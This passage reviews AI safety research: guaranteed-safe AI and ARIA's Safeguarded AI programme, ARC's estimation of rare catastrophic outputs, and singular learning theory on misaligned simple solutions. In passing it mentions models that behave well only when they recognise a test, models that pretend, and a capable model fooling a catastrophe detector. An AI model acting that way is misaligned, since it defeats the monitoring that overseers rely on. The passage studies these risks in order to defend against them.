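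*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with observations and switch to a cautious backup system when they diverge. The paper also defends guarantees over short periods. A verifier can check at each step that the backup could still bring the system to safety, which is easier than proving that the main AI will behave well indefinitely.

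These answers are convincing for power grids and vehicles. They are less convincing for a general assistant, because a more cautious world model can prove less. The vehicle's guarantee holds for wind of 0.3 per step but not 0.31. A model of human users that allows for every possible reaction would include reactions that make almost any answer harmful. The reply's example of a useful simplification is a simulated table-tennis robot that uses three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. It was good enough to beat most human players, but had no proven limit on its error.

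The main attempt to put the approach into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 with David Dalrymple as its director. ARIA later cancelled a planned phase in which teams would develop specialized AI systems. Dalrymple gave the reason in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), which was that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway.

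In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document from May 2026, the new director, Ammann, reports that £18 million moved from that phase to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027 and now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple had named a formally verified firewall as a likely demonstration.

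This makes the task easier, because a proof that a firewall is correct does not depend on the AI that wrote it. Ammann also expects neural certificates to help with systems too complicated for traditional proofs, since checking a certificate is much easier than finding one. But a verified firewall does not limit what the AI does elsewhere, and people still have to make sure the specification matches what they intend.

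### Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center wants to calculate the probability of a catastrophic output from a model's internal structure. If a detector C returns 1 for catastrophic outputs and 0 for all others, this probability is the average of C(M(x)) over the inputs x that the model M will receive. The average depends on the model's behaviour, covers untested inputs and concerns conduct that matters. Sampling can estimate it, but finding a failure with a probability of one in a trillion takes about a trillion samples.

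Knowing the structure can help in estimating the probability of a rare output. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, whereas finding the combination directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. The calculation assumes independence. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be a trillion times higher.

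The earlier network 3 max(0, x) + 5 max(0, −2x) shows how to estimate outputs without running any inputs. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average of max(0, x) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so the network's average output is 13 × 0.399, or about 5.19. Its output exceeds 30 only if x is above 10 or below −3, which has a probability of about 0.135 per cent. A sample of a hundred random inputs would include no such x 87 per cent of the time.

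The Center's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that something similar is possible for every kind of network. Given an explanation no longer than the network itself, up to a constant factor, an estimator G should satisfy

(G − E[M])² ≤ ε² Var(M)

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, which is what sampling achieves on average. Since the explanation could simply contain the answer, the full version requires accuracy on many randomly chosen questions about the network.

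The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the Center has not defined exactly. Roughly, its estimates may never rely on unseen inputs behaving like seen ones. Suppose the best available explanation predicts an average output of 0, but 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs are checked and all return 1. A mechanistic estimator raises its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, while sampling would give an estimate of 1. This restriction is useful if a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

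Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, prove a version for wide networks with random weights and polynomial activations. Their method starts with the input distribution and calculates the neurons' averages, variances and higher-order correlations layer by layer. For networks of width n and fixed depth, it can reach a given accuracy n times faster than sampling, if that accuracy is high enough.

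In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but with eight layers the most detailed calculation did worse than sampling. The method also estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent, using only as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would almost certainly have included no such event.

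These guarantees apply to random weights, and trained networks remain an open problem. The Alignment Research Center plans to record structure as training creates it and to update the explanation along with the weights. Ideally this would at most double the compute needed for training, which would meet the requirement that rechecking take little compute. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives another reason to watch training, which is that someone could scramble finished weights so thoroughly that no efficient analysis would reveal more than the network's inputs and outputs do. According to the same post, the Center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into an explanation.

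A former researcher at the Center raises a different objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Some regularities, such as "Obama" following "Barack", have no deeper explanation inside the network. But if we let explanations take such facts as given, we might also take it as given that the model always behaves well when asked, and so overlook a model that is only pretending.

In a 2026 reply in the comments, the Center says that explanations may assume only facts about the data, and that everything the network computes needs an explanation. Explanations should also prefer simple facts, which counts against assuming "this model always behaves well" because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. This answer is clearer than the one the Center had a year earlier, but nobody has tested it on a trained language model.

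Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives about a 10 per cent chance of achieving the most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network. If the programme fails, he sees a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. Even if estimation succeeded completely, researchers would still have to build the catastrophe detector, and a model more capable than the detector might learn to fool it.

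### Singular learning theory and simple wrong solutions

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues look further back, at how training data lead to one internal solution instead of another. They argue that most alignment methods work by shaping the training data, so developers need a theory of what the data produce. Their starting point is a result about Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible settings by how well they explain the data. After n examples, the total weight Z of the settings around a solution u is approximately given by

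−ln Z ≈ nL(u) + λ(u) ln n,

where L is the loss and λ the learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions.

Suppose that u is simple but misaligned, while v behaves as intended, fits the data better and is more complicated. Bayesian learning then prefers the misaligned solution as long as

n/ln n < (λ(v) − λ(u))/(L(u) − L(v)).

If the learning coefficients of two solutions differ by 90 and their losses by 0.01, the simpler solution is favoured for about the first 104,000 examples. If the solutions differ only on rare inputs, so that their losses differ by 0.0001, it is favoured for about the first 15 million. A dataset can therefore specify the right behaviour perfectly and still favour a simpler substitute, even with millions of examples.

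The formula has not been proved for gradient descent, which real training uses. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complicated one that fitted the training data better, as the formula would suggest. But the simple solution generalized, while the complicated one had memorized the examples. Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty because the model's actions affect the data it learns from.

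Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that trial and error has served AI well so far and may continue to do so. They reply that steam engines also began with tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics to prevent accidents once pressures and temperatures rose. The second is that networks are too complicated to understand. They reply that researchers have found recognizable structures in large language models, but they accept that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

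The learning coefficient does not indicate which solution is safe. In the example, u is misaligned only by assumption, and swapping the descriptions of u and v would not change any number in the formula. To choose data that favour good behaviour, developers would also need to know what each solution does on inputs outside the training set.
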